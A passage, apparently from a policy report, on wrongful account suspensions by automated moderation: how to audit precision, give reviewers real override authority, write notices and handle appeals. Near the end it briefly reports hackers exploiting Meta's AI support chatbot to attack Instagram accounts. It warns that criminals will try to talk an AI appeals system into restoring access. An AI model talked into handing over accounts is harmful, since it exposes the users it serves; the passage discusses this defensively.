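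Precision is more useful than any of these rates, and Meta has begun to publish it for content it removes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten removals was a mistake, but that fewer than one in 1,000 posts were wrongly removed. The second figure is much lower because it counts all posts, and most are never at risk of removal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. A business would want the same figure for suspended accounts.

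The EU has since introduced standard templates that require companies to report precision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The eight platforms reported precision for their automated moderation ranging from 86% for YouTube to 99.8% for X.

Those reports also show why accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% even though its software caught only 52% of violations, because almost all content breaks no rules and leaving it alone counts as a correct decision. In the invented example, a detector that never suspended anyone would be 99.9% accurate for businesses, compared with 99.5% for the one that catches 90% of abusers.

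Some of the platforms' figures are hard to believe. YouTube reported that its software caught 0.15% of violations in users' content but 99.96% in ads. Google had said in an earlier report that automated systems were the first to detect the vast majority of the content YouTube acts on, so the two reports probably measure different things. Trujillo and colleagues found many such inconsistencies. The templates also break down results by language, not by type of customer, so even perfect compliance would not show how often platforms wrongly suspend businesses.

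### How to audit suspensions

A provider can measure wrongful suspensions directly by having people investigate a random sample of all suspensions, whether or not the customer appealed. Google does something similar for contributions to Google Maps, such as reviews. People judged a random sample, and Google estimated that its automated decisions were 88% accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%. But its estimates by language ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Norwegian and Greek.

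The size of the sample determines how precise the estimate is. To be 95% confident of getting within a margin *e* of the true rate, an auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *r* × (1 − *r*) / *e*²

cases, where *r* is the expected rate of wrongful suspensions. If the auditor expects about 5% and wants to be within one percentage point, the answer is 1,825 cases. With only 100 cases, the margin would be more than four points either way.

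The auditor should draw a separate sample for each type of customer. If businesses made up 1% of suspensions, a single sample of 1,825 would include only about 18 businesses. Consumers, small businesses and large organisations could each have their own sample, and the auditor could add one for any trade that the detector seems to misclassify, such as bookkeeping. A provider that suspends only a few hundred businesses in six months should check them all.

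The people judging the cases should not know what the software decided. If they know every account they see was suspended, they may assume there was a good reason. The auditor can prevent this by mixing in accounts the provider left active and hiding the scores. Two people should judge each case separately, and a third should settle disagreements.

They also need the evidence that would have mattered at the time, including any explanation the customer gave. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms outside court, reports that in the vast majority of its account suspension cases, platforms cannot or will not supply the content it needs. Some businesses will object to outsiders reading their confidential files, so the auditor may need their permission and should report how many refused.

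Other cases will remain unclear even with full access. The auditor should not count these as correct suspensions. If 90 of the 1,825 were wrongful and the judges could not decide another 60, the report should give a range of 4.9% to 8.2%, before allowing for sampling error.

The judges will make mistakes too, and when wrongful suspensions are rare, even a few mistakes can distort the result. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the judges get 3% of cases wrong in each direction. They will report a rate of nearly 8%, mainly because they will wrongly clear some of the many guilty accounts. Similarly, Meta attributed much of an apparent rise in nudity and graphic violence in late 2025 to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled its samples. An auditor can test judges on cases with known answers and use the results to correct the estimate.

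The auditor can also use the accounts left active to check whether the threshold is in the right place. Many of these should come from just below it, because a random sample of 1,825 from all business accounts would contain only about two abusers at a base rate of 0.1%. If most accounts just below the threshold are abusive, the provider may be too cautious about suspending accounts. If most of those just above it are innocent, the threshold is probably too low for businesses.

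Someone outside the company should choose the sample and publish the result. Otherwise, the provider could leave out awkward cases or redefine a wrongful suspension after seeing the answers. The EU already requires outside audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there, according to KPMG, and Meta publishes its audits for Facebook and Instagram on its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page. But Anthropic calculated that it was well below that number in the six months to October 2025. The audits also test compliance with the Digital Services Act, which may not involve estimating how many suspensions were wrongful.

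An AI company or cloud provider could commission a narrower audit voluntarily, or a large customer could ask for one. The auditor would send the results to both the board committee and the named owner, so the owner could not withhold bad results.

### When to switch automatic suspensions off

Before the audit begins, the provider should decide what result would make it stop automated suspensions. The threshold formula gives an upper limit of *H* / (*W* + *H*) for the wrongful share of suspensions, above which they do more harm than good overall. In the phishing example, the limit is 1,000 / 37,000, or 2.7%. A provider should set its own limit lower, because at 2.7% suspensions cause as much harm as they prevent.

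An audit every six months would be too slow to catch a sudden fault. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period at the end of 2025. Meta watches for such problems by testing each new automated tool in shadow mode before fully launching it, then monitoring the number of appeals and how many succeed. Its engineers may investigate abnormal figures and can withdraw an AI tool that is clearly broken.

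Appeals can help the provider notice sudden problems, even though they can't be used to measure the true error rate. If the overturn rate for payroll companies jumps from 5% to 40% in a day, something has probably gone wrong. But customers may take days to appeal, so the provider should also check a small random sample regularly.

Suppose the provider suspends 20 organisations a day and investigates 50 of those suspensions each week. If the true rate of wrongful suspensions were 2.7%, it would find five or more wrongful suspensions in the weekly sample only about once in 90 weeks. If the rate had jumped to 15%, it would find that many in about nine weeks out of ten. The provider could therefore stop automatic suspensions as soon as it found five in a week's sample. It would still need the larger audit, because the weekly check would usually miss a smaller rise, such as a doubling from 2.7%.

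When the count reaches the limit, the software should stop suspending that type of customer without waiting for a meeting, send new cases to staff and alert the owner. It could still impose short holds if the same fault did not affect them. The owner could restart the suspensions only after engineers had found the cause and a fresh sample had shown that the fix worked.

The investigators will also find businesses that did nothing wrong but are still suspended. The provider should restore those accounts immediately, along with any others that the same mistake affected. Most of those others will not be in the sample, and some may have given up on appealing.

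## Giving reviewers the authority to override

Discovering a wrongful suspension helps a business only if someone who knows about the mistake can lift the suspension. Many providers employ reviewers for this, but some reviewers decide cases while others only approve the software's decisions. Customers cannot easily tell the difference, because a provider can truthfully write "our team reviewed the findings" in either case. Anthropic told Belo something similar before restoring the company's accounts.

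Reviewers can decide a case only if they have the authority to override the software. They also need the evidence, enough time to read it, a manager outside the team that owns the model, and protection from penalties for disagreeing with the software. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, adopts a similar list from earlier research. It adds that reviewers must want to prevent harm.

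### How reviewers lose the power to decide

Sometimes the provider hasn't built a way for reviewers to override the system. A review tool may have buttons for "confirm" and "escalate" but none for restoring an account. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations, gives the example of a hypothetical manager who receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the warning to the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct it.

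A rule can also take away a reviewer's power to override. Under a "zero tolerance" policy like the one Google's support cited to an Antigravity user, a reviewer may check whether a violation happened but not whether it justifies a suspension. When support is separate from enforcement, the customer explains the situation to an agent who has no power to act on it, and the explanation never reaches the reviewer who does.

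An auditor can test whether reviewers have the authority to override by asking one to restore a test account while the auditor watches. The auditor should also look up who made the last fifty reversals. If two senior engineers made them all, the reviewers do not have override authority, even if their job descriptions include it. If reviewers have confirmed several hundred cases under one rule without an override, the auditor should check whether the rule allows overrides.

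Reviewers also need a way to stop a faulty rule. If a reviewer restores four wrongly suspended bookkeepers in the morning, the software will still suspend a fifth in the afternoon. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets staff halt the whole system without risking reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

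Even when the override button works, a reviewer may lack the evidence needed to decide whether to use it. The reviewer in the bookkeeping firm's case saw only a score and five excerpts. The Dutch authority suggests asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm had, and whether they can get more if they don't. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

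The order of the evidence also matters, because people tend to stick with their first impression. A reviewer who first sees a red "0.86" may look for reasons to agree with it. The tool could instead show the account's activity and the customer's explanation first, and reveal the score after the reviewer has recorded a provisional view. An auditor should be able to see from the tool's logs how often reviewers open anything beyond the first screen.

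Quotas can leave reviewers too little time to read each case. A reviewer expected to handle 240 cases in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. The EDPS describes contractors for social media companies who have had seconds to judge a flagged post. It also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

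The EDPS checklist recommends setting a maximum number of cases per shift. To find out whether reviewers have enough time, an auditor could give experienced staff a sample of old cases with no time limit, then compare their times with those in the logs.

Reviewers' independence is harder to arrange. Each override is evidence that the model made a mistake, so a reviewer who works for the model's owner has to criticise their own boss's system. Yet the named owner needs authority over both the model and the reviewers. The best compromise is to give the model team and the reviewers separate managers who both report to that owner. An auditor should check who writes the reviewers' appraisals, and how often the model team suspends an account again after a reviewer has restored it.

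Independent reviewers also need the power to override the system. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Reviewers can be penalized for overriding suspensions even if nobody intends it. If a reviewer restores an account that then sends phishing emails, the log will record who restored it, whereas a customer whose suspension is wrongly confirmed may give up without anyone at the provider finding out about the mistake. Cautious reviewers soon learn that wrongly confirming a suspension is safer for them than wrongly lifting one.

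Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar effect among bail judges, who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would bear for mistakes. A recommendation to suspend could likewise protect a reviewer who follows it, while one who overrides it has to take the blame alone.

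Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above. According to the Dutch authority, a handbook told staff that the system recorded any change they made, and staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment.

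A provider still needs to record overrides to learn from them, but it should record confirmations just as carefully and check a sample of both. An auditor can then compare how the provider treated reviewers who wrongly restored an account with how it treated those who wrongly confirmed a suspension. If only the first group received warnings, reviewers have good reason to fear overriding the system.

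### What experiments show about human review

Even reviewers with all these advantages can make poor decisions, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in flight tasks Skitka and colleagues studied in 1999, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

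Expertise does not remove the bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms while an AI system suggested ratings. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and even experienced ones were susceptible.

Explanations can make reviewers' decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, those who saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation chose less accurately. A provider runs the same risk if its language model writes a neat reason for each suspension.

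*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts notice an AI system's mistakes by planting errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asking experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points out, but only 29% of those that were two points out. The experts rarely changed their own ratings, so the study is better evidence of whether people notice mistakes than of whether they act on them.

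Teaching videos are very different from suspended accounts, but EduPanel's figures illustrate what imperfect review might achieve. Suppose software recommends suspending 1,000 businesses, 100 of which are innocent, and reviewers act on every objection. At EduPanel's rates, they would save 44 innocent businesses and let 90 guilty ones go. The share of suspensions that are wrongful would fall from 10% to about 6.5%. That is an improvement, but 56 innocent businesses would still lose their accounts after a person had checked their cases.

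People also override software when the software is right. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

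Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But when its recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their review did not filter out the bad advice. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for more guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

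The most discouraging results come from real courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Overrides are difficult to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A provider has the same problem with suspended accounts. After adjusting for the missing outcomes, the researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

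Overrides can also introduce prejudice. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, cites a study of sentencing in which a defendant's age, job, marital status and race predicted whether the judge would depart from the algorithm's advice. A suspension reviewer might similarly trust a famous company more than a small foreign one that presents the same evidence.

But the other 10% of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* reports that a model given additional information about the cases became better at predicting these judges' decisions, which suggests that they were using that information. This is a strong reason to show reviewers evidence the software did not have. It also suggests that a provider should find out which reviewers make good overrides before letting all of them override alone.

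Other research is more encouraging about ordinary staff. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites evidence that workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Requiring approval therefore does not always stop staff from correcting mistakes, but waiting for approval takes time that a suspended business may not have.

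Software can also help reviewers without telling them what to decide. When someone does not respond to a debt lawsuit, a court may rule against them by default after checking that the creditor's documents meet certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to relevant evidence. The assistant improved their accuracy by 6% and cut their time on each requirement by more than 25%. A suspension reviewer could use a similar tool to find the invoices behind a score and the parts of the customer's records that might explain them.

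### When human review makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks evidence like this undermines the popular policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He surveyed 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify using flawed algorithms. It also lets agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability for the harm, and the blame can then fall on frontline staff.

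Green doubts that training can fully solve this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. The public could then review and approve the plan. He made a similar point about platforms when the *Financial Times* asked him about Google's system for catching spam accounts, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He said that human overseers have many cases and little time, and that people may not be good at judging bans of Gmail accounts.

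His argument applies to any executive who turns on automatic suspensions because "a human reviews every case". That is not evidence of safety if nobody has measured what the reviewers catch. The executive should first have to show the test results and how many wrongful suspensions would remain after review. EDPS adds that a system that people often need to correct is not ready for use.

But Green's evidence does not show that reviewing suspensions is hopeless. In many of the experiments on algorithms in courts, people have to make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and statistical models often do this better. A suspension reviewer usually has to find out what has already happened. For example, a reviewer can check whether a set of invoices belongs to a bookkeeper's clients by reading the invoices or phoning the firm. Tasks that involve checking documents,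 such as reviewing default judgments, are a closer comparison.

Reviewers' authority should depend on training and measured performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that the training include cases the software is known to have got wrong. Reviewers should also learn how each of their decisions turned out. New reviewers could need a colleague's signature until they have done well on test cases. They should need it to confirm a suspension as well as to lift one, because otherwise suspending the customer becomes the easier choice.

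### How many reviewers a provider needs

Reviewing appeals well takes many people. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If each took 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take 99,500 hours. If each reviewer spent 800 hours of the half-year on cases, or about 31 hours a week after allowing for holidays, training and meetings, Anthropic would need about 124 reviewers. Its published figures don't include how many reviewers it has or how much time they spend.

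Six months earlier, when the provider received 52,000 appeals, 16 reviewers would have been enough. If the team had stayed at 16, reviewers would have had just under two minutes for each appeal in 2026. A provider under this pressure can easily cut the time per case without anyone deciding that reviewers should stop reading the evidence.

If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, each 15-minute review costs $12.50, and all 398,000 reviews cost about $5 million. A business that loses $500 an hour while suspended loses $12.50 in 90 seconds. The provider may still consider the reviewers expensive, which is a reason to compare alternatives.

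| Design | Cases in six months | Staff time per case | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every appeal | 398,000 | 15 minutes | 124 |
| Review every appeal with an assistant that saves 25% of the time | 398,000 | about 11 minutes | 93 |
| Review every ban before it takes effect | 11.4 million | 15 minutes | about 3,560 |
| Review bans of dependent businesses before they take effect | 11,400 (assumed) | Two people for an hour each | about 29 |

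The last design gives each business eight times as much attention as an ordinary appeal, with less than a quarter of the staff needed to review every appeal. It also prevents the loss instead of ending it late. But it assumes that 0.1% of bans affect dependent businesses, and Anthropic does not publish the real share. If it were 1%, the provider would need 285 reviewers. Consumers would still need somewhere to appeal, so this design supplements the first one, although it should reduce the number of appeals from businesses.

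*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that targeted review works only if the right cases reach the reviewers. If the provider's software misclassifies a hospital's account as a consumer's, the reviewers will never see it. The provider should therefore check a sample of the cases that skipped review.

A provider could cut staff much further by letting AI decide appeals, but then a wrongly suspended business might never reach anyone with the authority to override the suspension.

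The averages also don't show surges. If appeals double for a week, a team with just enough people to handle 2,200 a day will never clear the backlog. The provider needs spare capacity, or a lower cap on automatic suspensions when the queue is long.

### Testing whether reviewers can and do override

A provider can test its reviewers by taking past suspensions that turned out to be mistakes, changing the names, and mixing them into the reviewers' normal queue. It should also include justified suspensions, because otherwise a reviewer who restored every account would get a perfect score. None of the test cases should be connected to a live account.

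The test should score the reviewer's final decision, since noticing a problem does not help the customer if the reviewer still confirms the suspension. A reviewer who catches 9 of 20 seeded mistakes could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 68%, so the provider should judge individuals over a longer period. With twenty cases per reviewer, it may still be able to find a problem with the whole team by combining everyone's results.

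Seeding can also show whether the software's score sways reviewers. Half the reviewers would see each case with the score and half without it. If the first group confirmed 70% of the wrongful suspensions and the second only 40%, the provider should hide the score until reviewers have formed a view. For everyday work, the Dutch authority suggests mixing randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select into the cases under review.

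Override rates are easier to collect. If the provider assigns cases at random, reviewers should have broadly similar rates. Where the average is 10%, the chance that 50 cases in a row deserve no override is about one in 200, so a reviewer who has confirmed all 50 may be approving them without reading. An unusually high rate is not a sign of quality, as the bail judges showed, and a low average may only mean that the software is accurate. The provider should compare each reviewer's rate with their results on seeded cases. It should not set a target for override rates, because reviewers would then override cases to meet it.

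Time per case can reveal problems with the tool as well as the staff. If reviewers usually confirm suspensions faster than anyone could open the files, they are not reviewing the evidence. The provider should also time confirmations and overrides separately. If confirming takes one click and overriding requires a 20-minute form, a reviewer with a quota has a strong reason to confirm.

The last test is whether a frontline support agent can stop a suspension within an hour. A pause of up to 24 hours while a reviewer looks at the case would be enough, with any function involved in the suspected abuse still blocked. The agent does not need the power to clear the customer. To keep fraudsters from exploiting the pause, the provider could allow only one per suspension, and only after the agent has confirmed the identity of one of the business's administrators.

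To run the test, the provider sets up a realistic business account with several users, suspends it without telling support, and has someone outside the enforcement team ask for help through the ordinary channels. It should measure the time until the users can log in again, not the time until support replies. Some tests should take place on Sunday evenings, when the bookkeeping firm uploaded its invoices. If the provider runs 20 tests and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so it should keep testing.

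To pass the tests at any hour, a provider could keep one reviewer on duty around the clock. Covering those 168 hours a week takes six people working up to 31 hours each, or eleven if two people must approve each decision. A small provider that can't afford this could instead pay a few senior employees to be on call, as many companies already do for technical failures. It should include them in the tests, because an on-call reviewer who has never used the restore button may not be able to find it at night.

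## Giving notice, hearing appeals and restoring accounts

On Monday morning the bookkeeping firm sent its provider an explanation without knowing that its invoices had caused the suspension. Even a reviewer who can override the suspension may struggle to use an explanation that addresses the wrong issue. The provider therefore has to write notices that an innocent customer can answer.

### When to warn first, and whom

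A warning lets a customer explain or fix a problem before losing anything, and it often costs little. Suppose a provider is 99% sure that a business is reselling access to its account, which costs the provider $50 a day. Five days' warning would cost about $250. In the earlier phishing example, a three-day suspension cost an innocent business $36,000. With a loss that large, even a 1% chance of innocence makes the expected loss from suspending without warning $360, so the warning is the better choice.

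If the abuse does more harm than that, the provider can put a hold on the function involved and still give the customer time to reply before suspending the account. It should skip the warning only if the customer could use that time to do serious harm that a hold would not prevent.

Penalties before a suspension should also relate to the violation. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions, concerns an Instagram account that Meta restricted ten times before permanently disabling it. Each restriction stopped the account holder from broadcasting live, although the violations were in ordinary posts. The Board doubted that this would change behaviour and suggested blocking new posts for a set period instead.

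A business with many users also needs to know whose activity led to the warning. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account. If a company serves 5,000 people through that account, it can't fix the problem until it knows which of them to investigate.

The provider should send warnings and suspension notices to every administrator, and to an emergency contact whose email does not depend on the suspended service. The agricultural firm's administrators heard nothing, while each employee received what looked like an accusation. Employees need only a short message saying that the provider has suspended the organisation and that their administrator has the details. If the provider suspects an administrator, or thinks a hijacker controls their login, it should contact someone else at the business.

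Customers also need a way to check that a notice is real, since an unexpected email about a locked account looks like phishing. The Board recommends a dashboard that shows the account's status, past violations and any pending appeal, and that customers can still open after losing the account.

### A poor notice and a good one

The bookkeeping firm's provider might have sent this:

> We have disabled your account because our systems detected activity that violates our usage policy. We take the safety of our community seriously. If you believe we have made a mistake, please complete the appeal form.

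The firm can't tell from this which of its twelve employees did something, or when. It doesn't know whether a person looked at the case, how long an appeal will take or whether the provider is about to delete its files. A better notice would give the firm something to answer:

> To the administrators and emergency contact (case 4471)
>
> At 21:10 on Sunday 22 March we suspended all 12 users in your organisation. We suspect a breach of rule 4.2, which bans processing stolen financial data.
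>
> At 19:40 that evening, the user j.marsh uploaded 300 documents containing names and bank account numbers. Our software flagged the upload. A reviewer read five excerpts and confirmed the finding, but did not know what your business does. No government asked us to act.
>
> If your clients gave you these documents, please tell us. An engagement letter from one or two of those clients would help. You can reply to this email, attach files or phone us at any hour.
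>
> Someone who took no part in this decision will answer by 21:00 on Monday. If you can't work in the meantime, phone us. Once we have confirmed your identity, we can restore access within an hour, with uploads blocked, until we decide.
>
> We will delete nothing while your appeal is open, or for 90 days afterwards. You can still download your files. We have stopped charging you.
>
> Office of the head of account suspensions

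The firm could settle the matter with one phone call and two letters. The provider has also admitted how little its reviewer read, so the firm knows what context to add. If a provider is unwilling to admit this, it should ask whether the review was good enough to justify a suspension.

The notice describes the breach as suspected, which matters more when the accusation is more serious. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’: Locked out Meta users accused of ‘vicious’ act* describes a restaurant owner, Rachel Froio, whose Instagram account Meta shut down over alleged child sexual exploitation. Froio believes the cause was a video of her staff captioned "love these kids", but without a reason from Meta she could only guess.

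### Whether reasons help abusers

Providers sometimes object that detailed reasons teach abusers to avoid detection. The risk is real, but it depends on what the provider discloses.

| What the provider discloses | What an innocent business can do | What an abuser learns |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Guess what caused the suspension | Very little |
| The rule, the user and the time | Find the activity in its own records | That the provider noticed something that user did |
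| The rule, the user, the time and the documents or messages | Explain them directly | What to disguise next time |
| The score, threshold and signals | Look for a technical mistake | How to stay just under the threshold |

Any suspended business should be told at least which rule it is accused of breaking, which user was involved and when. A thief who uploaded stolen invoices would learn nothing new from the user and the time. Someone running a thousand fake accounts can learn a good deal even without notice, by varying what each account does and seeing which ones stay open.

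Naming the documents is riskier. The provider could name them to businesses whose identity it has checked, but not to accounts opened the day before. It should show the score and the signals only to auditors and outside reviewers. In a few cases, such as a police investigation, even naming the user could do harm. A reviewer should then record why the provider is withholding the information and set a date to reconsider.

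Withholding reasons also leads innocent people to waste time investigating the wrong thing. Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. After Meta blocked her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, she searched the group's photo archive for anything that could have triggered the accusation and found nothing. She then remembered that Meta had warned her about logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. Hackers had taken over her accounts. She might have realized this at once if Meta had given her the date and location of the offending activity, which would not have revealed how it detects such material.

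Germany's regulator for online platforms received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, the most common was that a platform had restricted something without properly explaining why.

### What a fair appeal needs

An appeal should go to a reviewer who did not make the original decision and can see both the original evidence and the customer's explanation. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could appeal but could not explain why or attach evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

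On November 30, 2026, the Commission legally bound Meta to its promises to change this. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Three files would be enough for the bookkeeping firm's engagement letters, but a company answering for the conduct of 60 employees might need more.

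The provider should also set itself a deadline for deciding an appeal. For a dependent business, 24 hours is reasonable. If the provider misses the deadline, it should restore access and block only the function it suspects. If it rejects the appeal, it should respond to the customer's explanation in writing and let the customer appeal again with new evidence.

Businesses that are losing income need something faster. Meta promised faster review in October 2026, after Brazil's electoral court ordered it to treat the two presidential candidates equally and threatened a daily fine of about $98,000. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta's measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts, without the campaigns having to ask. The promise covered only two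 customers, but it shows that Meta considered a two-hour review practical under a court order.

Two hours can still be too long. That same month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Its administrators could not get back in for several more hours. A shop suspended on its busiest day of the year would have a similar problem, so it matters that the support agent can pause a suspension within an hour.

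If any customer can claim urgency, most will. The provider could automatically give priority to businesses it has already identified as dependent, and ask others to describe what has stopped working and what it is costing them. A customer that makes a false claim could lose priority in future.

Anthropic's current appeal page has some of these features. A customer logs in with the banned account and fills out a form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. If the customer's account is in good standing but Anthropic has paused an organisation they belong to, a screen lists each organisation on hold, with a button marked "Request a review". This separates an employee's conduct from the organisation's, which the notices to the agricultural firm's staff did not do.

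Individual customers on Anthropic's Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans can also export their data without contacting the company after a ban for violating its usage policy, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. The page does not describe a way to export an organisation's shared data while the organisation is on hold. It also gives no deadline for an answer, no faster route for urgent cases and no appeal outside the company, and it says replies are taking longer than normal.

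### Meta gives AI more of the work

In March 2026 Meta notified Camille Hanson, an English teacher in Portugal, that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband, Calvin, ran their teaching business through the accounts, which had nearly a million followers. Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception but did not identify a post. Hanson clicked a button to appeal. A week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

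The New York Times reported her case in July, and Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026) has the full report in Spanish. The newspaper asked Meta about five blocked accounts. Meta admitted that it had blocked two by mistake, including the Hansons', and restored the couple's accounts with an apology. It had blocked two others, including Rodney's, after hackers used them to break child safety rules, and it restored those too. Meta maintained that the fifth block was justified.

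The report appeared while Meta was handing more of this work to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It gave "appeals of account disablement" as an example of critical decisions in which people would keep "a key role". The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) went beyond the announcement by reporting that AI would also handle the appeals.

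That phrase could mean that a person decides every appeal, or only that people design and check the software that decides them. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to Financial Times reporting that Wallace cites. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. These figures don't show how many of the requests were appeals against account bans. The Next Web described Hanson's appeal as automated, but in the statements the Times printed, Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, did not say who or what had rejected it.

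More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its suspensions and have humans review appeals. Anyone can sign it, so the number is better evidence of anger than of wrongful suspensions.

Roberts replied that Meta's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. Even if that is right, the 13% figure covers moderation in general, so the tools could still do worse than people on business accounts. The total number of mistakes also depends on how many cases Meta acts on. If the tools made 87 mistakes where staff would make 100, and cheaper reviews led Meta to act on 15% more cases, the total would return to about 100.

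Roberts also pointed out that Meta's older AI tools had blocked all five accounts, so the cases are not evidence against the new tools. They are still evidence about Meta's appeals, because Hanson appealed and Meta upheld a decision that it later admitted was wrong. More accurate detection would reduce the number of people wrongly blocked, but it would not help those who were still blocked by mistake.

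Meta found the mistake only after a newspaper asked. The year before, more than 500 people contacted the BBC about Facebook and Instagram bans. Meta often reversed the bans that the BBC raised with it, according to *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*, a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished.

### Whether an AI may decide an appeal

An AI can answer an appeal in seconds at any hour, and it may read 300 invoices more carefully than a tired reviewer. A provider that tests it on old cases might find that it performs better than the staff. For many consumer accounts, a quick answer from an AI is better than a human answer in three weeks.

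The main difficulty with having an AI hear appeals is that it may repeat the first system's mistakes. Suppose 100 wrongly suspended businesses appeal, and 80 of them were suspended because the classifier misread ordinary invoices. An appeals model trained on the same examples might misread those invoices too. If it did, and caught 15 of the other 20 mistakes, it would restore only 15 businesses. A person who caught half of all the mistakes, whatever their cause, would restore 50.

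The Oversight Board makes the same point in its decision on the Instagram account, arguing that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. The Board thinks AI could make reviews more accurate if it took account of what users write. But it wants companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can end an account.

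One compromise is to let AI accept appeals but not reject them. Wrongly rejecting an appeal prolongs the harm to an innocent business, but if the AI wrongly restores an abuser, the provider usually gets another chance to catch them. However, criminals will try to talk the AI into letting them in. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. An AI that can restore accounts should therefore return access only to the existing administrators and be unable to change their passwords or contact details.

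Only a person should reject an appeal from a dependent business, though an AI could gather the evidence and restore accounts in the clearest cases. For an ordinary account, the AI could reject the first appeal as long as the customer can then ask for a person to review it. The named owner should answer for rejections by both the AI and the human reviewers, and should test both on the same seeded cases.

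### Review outside the company

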